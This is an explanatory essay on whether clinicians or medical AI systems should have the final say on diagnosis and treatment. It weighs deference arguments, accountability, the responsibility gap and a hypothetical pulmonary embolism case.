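# Who should have the final say in medical decisions when AI recalls more of the literature than clinicians do

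## What final clinical authority means and how AI has put it in question

Final clinical authority is the power to settle which diagnosis a clinical team acts on or which treatment it offers, subject to the patient's consent. In most hospitals and clinics, the treating clinician, usually a doctor, holds this authority. This has always been partly because years of training and practice gave that person a better grasp of the illness than anyone else at the bedside. Artificial intelligence (AI) has weakened that reason. Medical AI systems now draw on more published research and recorded cases than any clinician can remember, and they score higher than physicians on several tests of diagnosis. When the system recommends one course and the doctor prefers another, giving the doctor the final say needs a better justification than habit, or the arrangement needs to be replaced.

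### Who decides in ordinary care

The doctor examines the patient, works out what is probably wrong and recommends something. The patient then agrees or refuses. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, treats that choice as the patient's right in *Decision making and consent*. A refusal counts even when the doctor thinks it foolish. The GMC tells doctors not to assume that a patient lacks capacity, the mental ability to make a decision, just because the decision is unwise.

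A patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. If a patient asks for a treatment that the doctor believes would not help, the GMC expects the doctor to find out why the patient wants it. A doctor who remains unpersuaded should decline to provide it, explain why and mention the patient's right to a second opinion. The doctor therefore has a large say in which treatments the patient can choose from.

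The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023) built on an earlier ruling that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend. The earlier ruling left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The court held that doctors do, using professional judgement within limits set by law. But Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a commentary from a set of barristers, explains that a doctor who has identified several reasonable treatments cannot mention only the one they prefer. This matters for AI because whoever draws up the list of treatments shapes the patient's choice. An AI system with a strong influence over that list would have considerable power even if every patient made the final decision.

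Colleagues and institutions also have a part in the decision. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, expects a physician who uses AI in team care to consult the other licensed professionals involved while keeping ultimate clinical responsibility (*WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, 2025). The institution sets the outer limits. In an example from Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, whether a patient goes to intensive care may depend on free beds and hospital protocols as well as on the prognosis and the patient's consent. These institutional limits are not medical facts about the patient, and they would still apply to a system with perfect recall of the literature.

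### Knowing best, deciding, and being accountable

The treating doctor usually does three jobs at once, and because one person does them they are easy to mistake for a single job.

One kind of authority comes from knowing best. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority when its judgement gives others reason to set aside their own assessment of the evidence. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) takes a demanding version of this idea from the philosopher Arnon Keren, in which an authority's word is a reason to stop weighing the evidence rather than one more piece of evidence to weigh. Most people treat a pharmacist this way when they ask whether two drugs are safe together. They accept the answer without reading the trials.

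The power to decide is a different matter, and so is accountability. The accountable person or body must explain a decision and bear its professional, moral or legal consequences. Pozzi and colleagues tie accountability to being answerable, which requires that someone be able to reconstruct for the patient the reasons behind the chosen treatment.

Medicine already divides knowledge, decisions and responsibility between people in small ways. A radiologist often understands a scan better than the surgeon who reads the report, yet the surgeon decides whether to recommend an operation. A trainee may decide on a plan overnight that a senior doctor has to answer for the next day. This works tolerably well because these people can question one another and a regulator or court can hold any of them accountable. An AI system may be the best-informed source on a case, but it has no licence that a regulator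 could revoke and cannot pay damages.

Two common arguments are therefore usually incomplete. One is that the AI system should decide because it knows more, but this doesn't explain why the best-informed source should also hold the power. The other is that the doctor should decide because the doctor is accountable, which leaves open why accountability could not move, for instance to the hospital or the developer. The World Medical Association wants final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment to lie always with the physician, but in the same statement it also wants accountability shared among developers, health organisations and physicians in proportion to their roles. These positions are consistent only if answering to the patient is separate from paying for the harm.

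### What the systems are and how much they do alone

Much of the recent argument concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict the next words. Developers then train them to answer questions and follow instructions. A medical language model may be a general model that doctors ask medical questions, or one that a company has adapted for clinical work.

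The model stores what it learned as billions of numerical settings rather than as a library of documents. When it answers from those settings alone, without looking anything up, it is using recall from training. Many medical products add retrieval, in which the software searches documents when the clinician asks a question and gives the model the passages it finds. With retrieval, the answer can point to a particular paper for the doctor to check, whereas recall from training may leave the doctor with no source to check. Either method can produce a fluent wrong answer. The model may make something up when it relies on recall, and with retrieval the search may find the wrong paper or the model may misread the right one.

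Clinicians use both general and specialised AI products. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak describes a dispute over a study in which leading general models scored higher than OpenEvidence, a popular medical search product. Spichak also notes that there is little independent evidence on whether any of these products improves patients' outcomes. Many medical AI systems are not language models, such as those that only read scans or only calculate a risk.

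How much a system does by itself depends more on how it is used than on the software. In decision support, the software offers information or a suggestion, which affects care only if a clinician chooses to use it. With a clinician in the loop, a clinician must review the output before it affects care, as when a draft prescription waits for a signature. Both arrangements produce hybrid care, in which clinician and system contribute to the same decision. Autonomous AI is a system whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

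The labels in use do not always match these. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, maintains the codes that describe medical services on American bills, and the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, sorts AI software for that purpose. "Assistive" software supplies data and leaves the interpretation to a professional. "Augmentative" software produces something new, such as a risk score, but no conclusion. "Autonomous" software reaches conclusions of its own, at three levels:

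- At Level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation.
- At Level II it is about to act, and gives a clinician a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for example through an alert.
- At Level III it starts the treatment itself and carries on unless a clinician steps in.

Level I software is "autonomous" only in that it does its own interpreting. Its output still goes through a clinician before it affects the patient, so this is clinician-in-the-loop use. Level III is fully autonomous. Level II is hard to classify because the answer depends on whether anyone reads the alert.

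### A small clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues developed a hypothetical case with clinical experts, and it is useful because both sides have a reasonable position. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a minor branch of the lung's arteries.

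Untreated acute pulmonary embolism can kill as many as 30% of patients, but that figure is for the condition in general. Clots this small may not always need treatment, especially in someone who bleeds easily. The standard treatment is anticoagulants such as heparin, which keep clots from growing and new ones from forming but also raise the risk of bleeding. The evidence on whether to treat such small clots is mixed, and clinical guidelines don't settle the question.

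The hospital's system, PE-TER, recommends treatments for this condition. PE-TER is imaginary, and Pozzi and colleagues knew of no real system that does this job. PE-TER's options include close monitoring without drugs, a short course of anticoagulants with a lower bleeding risk, full-dose anticoagulation, and clot-dissolving drugs for massive clots. The hospital's clinicians have used it routinely for more than five years, and it performs about as well as they do. For this patient, PE-TER recommends full-dose anticoagulation, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without drugs.

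PE-TER compares the patient's data with the records of similar patients, among whom the full dose gave the best results. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable and responsive, and has heard the patient worry about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them. Both recommendations are cautious, PE-TER's about the clot and Dr Parker's about bleeding.

Pozzi and colleagues describe PE-TER's comparison group as stable and generally healthy patients, which is a strange match for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. A reader could fairly suspect that the system chose the wrong comparison group. But Dr Parker has no obvious way to confirm that from the recommendation alone, and real clinicians may well be in the same position.

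If Dr Parker drops her own view and prescribes the full dose because PE-TER recommended it, she defers to the system. If the recommendation leads her to re-examine the scan and she changes her mind about what it shows, she has been persuaded. If she rejects the recommendation and goes ahead with monitoring, she overrides it. Careless deference may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, and a careless override may reflect algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is known to be more accurate.

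The patient can refuse anticoagulants whatever PE-TER or Dr Parker thinks. Under the *McCulloch* ruling, a British doctor who judged anticoagulation a reasonable option would also have to mention it, even if they recommended something else. But somebody still has to decide whether it is reasonable and which course to recommend, and many patients will follow the recommendation.

The problem can also be more severe than it is in this case. PE-TER performs about as well as clinicians, so Dr Parker is not setting her judgement against a source with a better record than her own. She would be under much more pressure to defer to a system that was clearly more accurate than she was.

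### How common clinical use has become

Doctors now consult AI often enough for such disagreements to matter in practice. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. It found that 72% had brought at least one named use of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% is less reliable because it also counts the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% two years earlier. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

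These are doctors' own reports, and their use of AI has changed since. In November 2026, Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* reported a survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians, in which more than half of respondents said they use AI every day. Doximity offers AI tools, so it has an interest in the result.

Usage logs are better evidence of how clinicians use AI than surveys are. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research from October 2026 on how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent 270 million queries over that period. About 52% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and about 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians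 often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a bad answer. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause students and trainees to lose skills, which researchers call deskilling, while 28% had the same level of concern about their own skills. In August 2026, EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reported that 99% of respondents to a survey by Sermo, another physicians' network, said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

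That is strong evidence of what doctors want, but doctors are an interested party. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, reports that AI working alone outperforms people using the same AI on some complex reasoning tests. Such tests leave out much of what clinicians do. It is therefore an open question who should decide the diagnosis or treatment when the system and the clinician disagree, and who should answer for the result. Some people would defer to the system, some would keep the decision with a clinician, and others would divide authority by task and by type of disagreement.

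## The case for deferring to the AI system

The case for deference starts from a duty that doctors already accept. Patients come to a clinician for good judgement, and a clinician who knows of a better judgement and ignores it has let the patient down. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A clinician owes the patient the most reliable judgement available.
2. For some tasks, the AI system's judgement is the most reliable one available.
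3. Clinicians cannot reliably pick out the cases in which the system is wrong.
4. Therefore, for those tasks, clinicians should defer to the system when they disagree with it.

The patient could still refuse whatever the system recommended. What would change is which recommendation the patient hears.

### What the premises need

Few people dispute the duty to offer the most reliable judgement, but it fits some questions better than others. One reader can be more reliable than another at telling whether a scan shows a clot, because that question has a right answer. The decision to treat the clot depends partly on how much the patient minds the risk of bleeding, which accuracy scores don't measure.

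The claim that the system is more reliable holds only if it outperforms the clinician who would otherwise decide, with the patients and information it would have in practice. Outperforming general physicians on written cases is weak evidence that it would outperform a specialist who has examined the patient.

The argument also needs the claim about spotting errors, because even a fair comparison of averages doesn't show whether doctors can tell when the system is wrong. Suppose that in 100 cases the system is right in 90 and the doctor in 80. They are both right in 75 and both wrong in 5, so only the system is right in 15 and only the doctor in the other 5. A doctor who always defers gets 90 right. A doctor who could recognise the 5 cases in which only the doctor is right, and override only there, would get 95. But a doctor who overrides in all 20 cases where just one of them is right gets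 80. Overriding beats deference only if the doctor's overrides include more of those 5 cases than of the 15 in which only the system is right.

The argument allows that doctors will catch some errors, as long as their overrides turn more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. This condition becomes easier to meet as the system improves. At 99.9% accuracy, the doctor has an error to correct in only one case in a thousand, and an override in any of the other 999 can only do harm. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this point in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026).

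Counting cases this way treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the 5 patients helped by overriding the AI would otherwise have died, and the 15 correct answers changed to wrong ones led only to an extra blood test, overriding would be the better policy despite its lower score.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians struggle to tell good advice from bad. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two studies in which clinicians did worse after researchers gave them flawed AI suggestions. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop* that patients cannot rely on a reviewing clinician as a failsafe. This supports deference less than it might seem to. If clinicians miss the system's errors, letting them override it is a bad policy, but nobody catches those errors, and the patient's safety depends entirely on how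 good the system is.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The argument is much older than modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert uses judgment to weigh information about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table does the weighing. He reviewed about twenty studies, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of them, formulas that were crude by today's standards did at least as well as the expert.

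Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but you know that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. Ignoring the formula is clearly right here, because anyone can check that the leg is broken, and the injury will almost certainly keep the professor at home.

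In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions like the broken leg, so their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. This is the same problem with overriding as in the example of 100 cases.

William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material, which weakens the argument that talking to the patient gives the doctor an advantage. However, many of the studies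 concerned psychological predictions, and prediction is only part of a treatment decision.

Language models narrow this exception because a doctor can type in an unusual fact and ask again, whereas Meehl's formula had no input for the broken leg. If the model changes its answer, it and the doctor may no longer disagree. The doctor could then justify an override only with facts that nobody has entered, that are hard to put into words, or that the model has plainly mishandled.

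### From better predictions to a duty

The case for deference needs an argument that clinicians ought to follow formulas, as well as evidence that formulas predict well. Bjerring and Busch (2021) give one in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that once AI surpasses practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, which they think is arguably only a matter of time, practitioners will have a prima facie duty to align their medical verdicts with the system's. A prima facie duty holds unless something weightier overrides it. This one is partly professional and partly epistemic, since it is hard to justify sticking with your own answer when you know another source is more reliable and have no particular reason to doubt it this time.

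But Bjerring and Busch also worry about where this leads, because they expect the best systems to be black boxes whose workings practitioners cannot meaningfully understand. In patient-centred medicine, the doctor and patient share information and reason together about the options. A doctor who doesn't know why the system recommends surgery can pass on the recommendation but can't reason much about it with the patient. So a doctor who follows the evidence may still fall short of patient-centred care.

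Their duty leaves some room for experience. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Bjerring and Busch accept that a practitioner's hard-to-articulate know-how may sometimes excuse departing from the system's advice, but the practitioner must justify doing so. This exception is looser than Meehl's, because anyone can check a broken leg, whereas a trained hunch may be the kind of judgement that produced too many exceptions.

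Language models also ease the conflict a little because they can generate reasons in ordinary words. Those reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer, but they can still be good, and a doctor and patient can examine them as they would another doctor's.

Holm (2023) contrasts two views about when clinicians may use the output of an opaque system. On the Validation View, they may use it if the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. On the Explanation View, which Holm defends, they must also have access to an explanation of why the system produced the output. The argument for deference needs something close to the Validation View, because if doctors may act only on explanations they find convincing, they again have the final say.

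Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens made a milder case for deferring in 2020. They imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give the algorithm's answer without knowing how it was reached. Even so, in a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, Grote and Berens call deferring "a reasonable choice", because the algorithm's developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts.

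Under this version of the argument, the algorithm should prevail even if it is only as good as the dermatologist, because more experts contributed to it. That seems a fairly weak reason to defer to it. An algorithm that learns from experts' labels can also learn the mistakes those experts share, and the dermatologist learned from experts too.

### When the law might require deference

Doctors may end up deferring to AI for legal reasons, even if philosophical arguments don't persuade them. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predicted that American malpractice law would push doctors to defer. The law judges doctors against the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent clinician would have done. Froomkin and colleagues argue that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better in some specialty, that standard will require its use. Patients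 could then sue hospitals and treating physicians who relied on human diagnosis alone. A doctor who overrode the machine would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk", because the machine was more likely to be right.

Froomkin and colleagues thought this would be a bad outcome, for a reason the premises leave out. Suppose a system consistently misdiagnoses a certain set of symptoms and doctors act on its diagnoses. The medical records then fill up with patients treated for the wrong disease, and a later system that learns from those records has no examples of the right diagnosis leading to better results. Meanwhile the specialty has been shrinking, so fewer doctors are left who might notice the error. Froomkin and colleagues call this a "diagnostic monoculture".

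The objection is serious because deferring could be the right choice for each patient and still make care worse for later ones. They proposed changing the law so that the standard of care requires meaningful participation by a physician. They admitted that this could be expensive, since someone would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor. A cheaper answer might be to keep testing the systems against results that don't depend on their own diagnoses, such as biopsies or later scans, though not every condition offers such a check.

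### The JAMA essay

The most prominent recent statement of the case appeared in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. Ezekiel Emanuel wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the same university, and two figures from the AI industry, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

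- drawing out the relevant information from a patient
- producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

Emanuel and colleagues go beyond deference. They claim that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who corrects the AI will probably make care worse. They base this on algorithm aversion, deskilling and meta-analyses of human-AI teams. They argue against the view that the best care will come from physicians with AI and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class", a phrase from a book by Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco.

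An argument for deference without exceptions turns into an argument for autonomous AI, because a clinician who always adopts the system's answer adds cost and delay but doesn't change the decision.

The forecast is more cautious than some of the coverage. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes its prediction that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for real-world cognitive tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". AI that is ready may still not be in use. Emanuel told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment all need settling before AI care can spread widely, and that none of them is set up for it.

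Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the essay's substantial caveats. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. A few studies since 2024 found that physicians matched or beat AI, for instance on cases with atypical features and on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Language models also remain unpredictable in some tests designed to make them fail. And many cognitive tasks are tied to physical procedures, such as surgery and childbirth, that robots can't yet perform alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

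However, today's systems are probably better than the ones in most of the studies. Most of that research predates reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and epocrates notes that many researchers tested models without any setup for the clinical task. But Emanuel and colleagues also dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That may well be fair, but it means the size of AI's lead depends on which studies one thinks are too old to count.

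Three of the four authors have relevant business roles. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that uses AI, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Khoslas could gain directly if regulators stopped requiring a clinician's involvement. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic.

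These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose their studies, but they don't make the argument wrong. The oncologist Vinay Prasad points out that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. Physicians who defend the physician's role also have an interest in the answer.

### What the critics answered

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, a response to the essay, the physician Sumant Ranji asks whether the studies measure the right thing. He notes that decades of attempts to improve hospital care often improved a measurable process, such as following a guideline, without improving patients' health. His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which decision support from a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often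 treatment failed.

That is a good objection to treating test scores as proof of better care, but a weaker one to AI working alone, because the Kenyan clinicians were using the AI as support. Emanuel and colleagues could reply that they expect this kind of hybrid arrangement to disappoint. The trial doesn't establish which explanation is right. Southwick reports that Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, argued on social media that the claim "remains unproven" because none of the studies came from real-world medicine.

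Wachter conceded the most, agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. His doubt was about patients, who usually don't know which details of their illness matter. In an Oxford study he cited, AI did much worse when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a written clinical summary.

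In a response published in full in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on someone else's symptoms rather than describing their own. A person told about the worst headache of someone's life might type "bad headache", while the person who had it would not. They also cited a study of 461 real patient visits in which the AI questioned patients directly and recommended better treatments than physicians who could see its advice. This partly answers Topol as well, though the physicians may not have read that advice.

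Wachter also thinks the essay neglects the other work physicians do. Similarly, a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover too late that the doorman also greeted guests and watched the street. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen doesn't cause deaths, whereas physicians make many deadly mistakes, so keeping physicians in the loop will do more harm than good.

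John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, sides with Wachter. The Medical Republic quotes him as saying that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". That may be true, but the extra work doctors do doesn't obviously require the power to decide. Prasad notes that a patient with cancer might get as much comfort from a nurse with a good bedside manner as from an oncologist. If that is right, a hospital could keep the human contact and still let the system choose the treatment. The doorman objection is strongest where the extra work changes the decision, such as when a patient mentions something in conversation that they hadn't told anyone.

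Prasad finds the essay's thesis entirely possible but sees little value in arguing about forecasts. Vinod Khosla has since made a more practical proposal in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, where he and a co-author dispute that doctors must always have the final say and call for a willingness to experiment with models of care that put AI in control. They disclose that doctors supervise the AI at the start-up Khosla has backed. An experiment is easier to defend than general deference because it could produce the outcome data that Ranji wants.

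### Deference and the small clot

The argument is weak in the case of Dr Parker's patient, mainly because PE-TER is no better than the clinicians. The duty that Bjerring and Busch describe applies only to a superior system, so it gives Dr Parker no reason to choose full-dose anticoagulants over her own plan of close monitoring. Grote and Berens's milder view adds little support, because PE-TER's recommendation comes from the outcomes of similar patients rather than from a panel of experts whose opinion could break the tie.

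By Meehl's standard, not all of Dr Parker's reasons are good. She is reassured that the patient is stable, but PE-TER already took that into account when it chose its comparison group. The history of bleeding is a better candidate for a "broken leg" exception, although it isn't rare and a competent developer would have included it. If Dr Parker could establish that PE-TER had compared this patient with people who had no such history, that checkable fact would undermine the recommendation, and even a firm believer in deference should let her override it.

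Pozzi and colleagues object to deference on two broader grounds. They think that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated, and that deference undervalues tacit knowledge and what patients say about their illness. The strength of the first objection depends on the date and the task, and it will weaken wherever systems keep improving. The objection about what patients say is more durable, as the case of Dr Parker's patient shows.

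If PE-TER were clearly better than any doctor at predicting which patients will have another clot and which will bleed, Dr Parker should use its probabilities in place of her own. She would still have to work out how bad a serious bleed would be compared with another clot for this patient, who has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and is worried about taking them again. The full dose gave the "best" results in PE-TER's records only by a particular measure, which this patient might not agree with.

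## The case for keeping the decision with a clinician

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that clinicians should make treatment decisions. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), their main reason is that an AI system can't answer for the outcome as a clinician can. They agree that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases and health records.

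The argument from accountability is stronger than the claim that doctors know best, because it still holds when a model outperforms them on a test. People also argue that treatment has no single right answer, that clinicians know things that aren't in the record, and that patients want an identifiable person to be responsible. Any of these could be true without showing that the clinician should have the final say.

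### Treatment has no single right answer

Parsons and Rodman argue that choosing a treatment, unlike finding a clot, means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, pointing out that trials and guidelines are skewed towards the populations that researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or goals that the trials didn't measure.

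Suppose, using invented figures, that full-dose anticoagulants would prevent three further clots and cause two serious bleeds in 100 patients like Dr Parker's. The full dose is better for a patient who thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad, but monitoring is better for one who thinks a bleed is more than one and a half times as bad, because two bleeds then outweigh three clots. Two patients with the same scan and odds could therefore reasonably choose differently, and a system that had read every paper on the subject couldn't work out the right choice from the papers alone.

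However, that calculation takes its odds from the evidence and its weights from the patient, and doesn't include the doctor's own preferences. A language model could ask the patient about bleeding and adjust its recommendation. So the argument seems to support the patient's authority more than the clinician's. Doctors also have their own attitudes to risk, and some of Dr Parker's caution about bleeding may be hers rather than the patient's.

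The best answer to this is that few patients arrive having decided how much each outcome matters to them. A radiation oncologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) said that patients can feel "completely lost" when choosing between two equally valid options. Somebody has to help them form a view, and a clinician who knows them may be good at it. This is a strong reason to keep the conversation between patient and clinician, but a weaker reason to give the clinician the final say, since the person who helps a patient form a view can also steer it.

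### What the record leaves out

Clinicians often say that they notice things no AI system has access to. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025) found many versions of this claim when they reviewed 58 academic articles for *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*. According to these articles, clinical reasoning needs experience, intuition and sensitivity to context, and doctors pick up vague signs and changes in tone of voice. But the review collected arguments, not tests of whether such cues improve decisions. Its last search was in September 2023, so it missed most of the research on today's language models.

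In *Many roads lead to Rome*, a Belgian interview study by Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), one physician says that "both me and my patient benefit from the road that I know best." Suppose the literature slightly favours one operation, but the only surgeon available has performed it twice and the alternative 500 times. The alternative may well be safer for this patient, but a system that had only the published results would recommend the one the literature favours.

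The hospital could fix that by giving the system its surgeons' records. A doctor can add most missing facts, as with Meehl's broken leg, and some clinics already use ambient scribes, which listen to the consultation and draft the notes. The system would still lack facts that are hard to put into words, such as how an abdomen feels under the hand or how long a patient hesitates before claiming to take their pills. A clinician may learn these things by examining the patient, but not by approving recommendations on a screen.

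The argument is strongest when the system gives no warning that something is missing. A radiologist told Koshmanova and colleagues that the software never indicates a gap in its knowledge and always produces an answer. The physicians in that study thought AI would be most valuable in diagnostic grey zones, but they trusted its output least in those cases.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

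Parsons and Rodman argue that accountability improves decisions. They say a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again also thinks about which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

This is plausible, but a personal stake can also distort a decision. A doctor who fears a complaint may order a needless scan or avoid a risky operation the patient would have wanted. Having nothing to lose also doesn't make an AI system careless. Only data on patients' outcomes could show whether the doctor's stake helps on balance.

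The other claim, that someone must answer for the decision afterwards, is harder to dismiss. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it. When an infusion pump delivers a lethal dose, the manufacturer is at fault if the nurse followed the manual; otherwise the nurse is. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this rule fails for machines that learn as they operate, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. When such a machine causes harm, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. He concluded that society must either do without these machines or accept that nobody is responsible for such harm.

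Giving a clinician the final decision means that a person made the choice, but this closes the responsibility gap only if the clinician had real control. The physicians in Koshmanova and colleagues' study accepted that responsibility was theirs, but pointed out that they don't control how the systems are designed or work. One radiologist said it would be better if the developers took responsibility. If Dr Parker has four minutes to decide and no way to check PE-TER's comparison group, naming her as responsible gives the patient someone to blame without giving anyone more control.

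Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define real control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a soldier might do no more than press a button when a computer said so. They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. PE-TER's recommendation, for example, should change if the patient dreads a bleed more than a clot.
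- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each case, so a system that acts alone could in principle meet both. A clinician who signs forty recommendations an hour without understanding them does nothing to satisfy either. A legal duty of human oversight would be open to the same doubt if a signature were enough to fulfil it. The account therefore supports requiring that a human be responsible, but it doesn't show that this human must be the treating clinician.

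### Answering for a system instead of a case

The main objection to the accountability argument is that a hospital or a company could answer for a treatment system much as the director of a hospital laboratory answers for automated blood tests. The director is responsible for thousands of results without seeing them. Laboratory staff choose the analyser, test it on samples with known values and investigate when its readings drift. A hospital or a company could similarly test a treatment system, monitor its results and compensate the patients it harms.

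If that works, the responsibility gap narrows too. A developer who can't predict which patients the system will fail may still know that it fails about one in 200, and can accept responsibility for that rate before anyone uses the system. Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning during use, but many medical systems don't change between updates, so testing them is more informative.

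The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*). Doctors are also seeking a liability shield from AI mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*), and the American Medical Association has proposed how to divide responsibility among several parties (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Both are a little awkward for the argument that clinicians should have the final say because they can be held accountable.

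Parsons and Rodman reply that ownership of a decision "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. A company that answers for its system's error rate can tell a patient that the system fails one person in 200, but that figure doesn't explain why the full dose was right despite this patient's history of bleeding, or why nobody took their worry about anticoagulants into account. Pozzi and colleagues' idea of being answerable also supports this view. The laboratory is an imperfect comparison too, because a doctor reads the blood result before anyone acts on it and may notice that it makes no sense, while a system with the final say could choose a treatment that nobody reviews.

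The reply is convincing for decisions that depart from standard care or trade one harm against another, where a patient can fairly ask for reasons. It is less convincing when the AI system does much better. Suppose that, by the patients' own standards, doctors chose the wrong treatment for 10 patients in 100 and a system working alone did so for 5. Keeping the decision with an accountable doctor would then mean that five more patients in every 100 got the wrong treatment, and a good explanation afterwards might not console them. Parsons and Rodman hold that clinicians can't delegate this work however accurate AI's diagnoses become. Better AI performance wouldn't refute that position, but its defenders still have to decide how much harm to accept for the sake of accountability.

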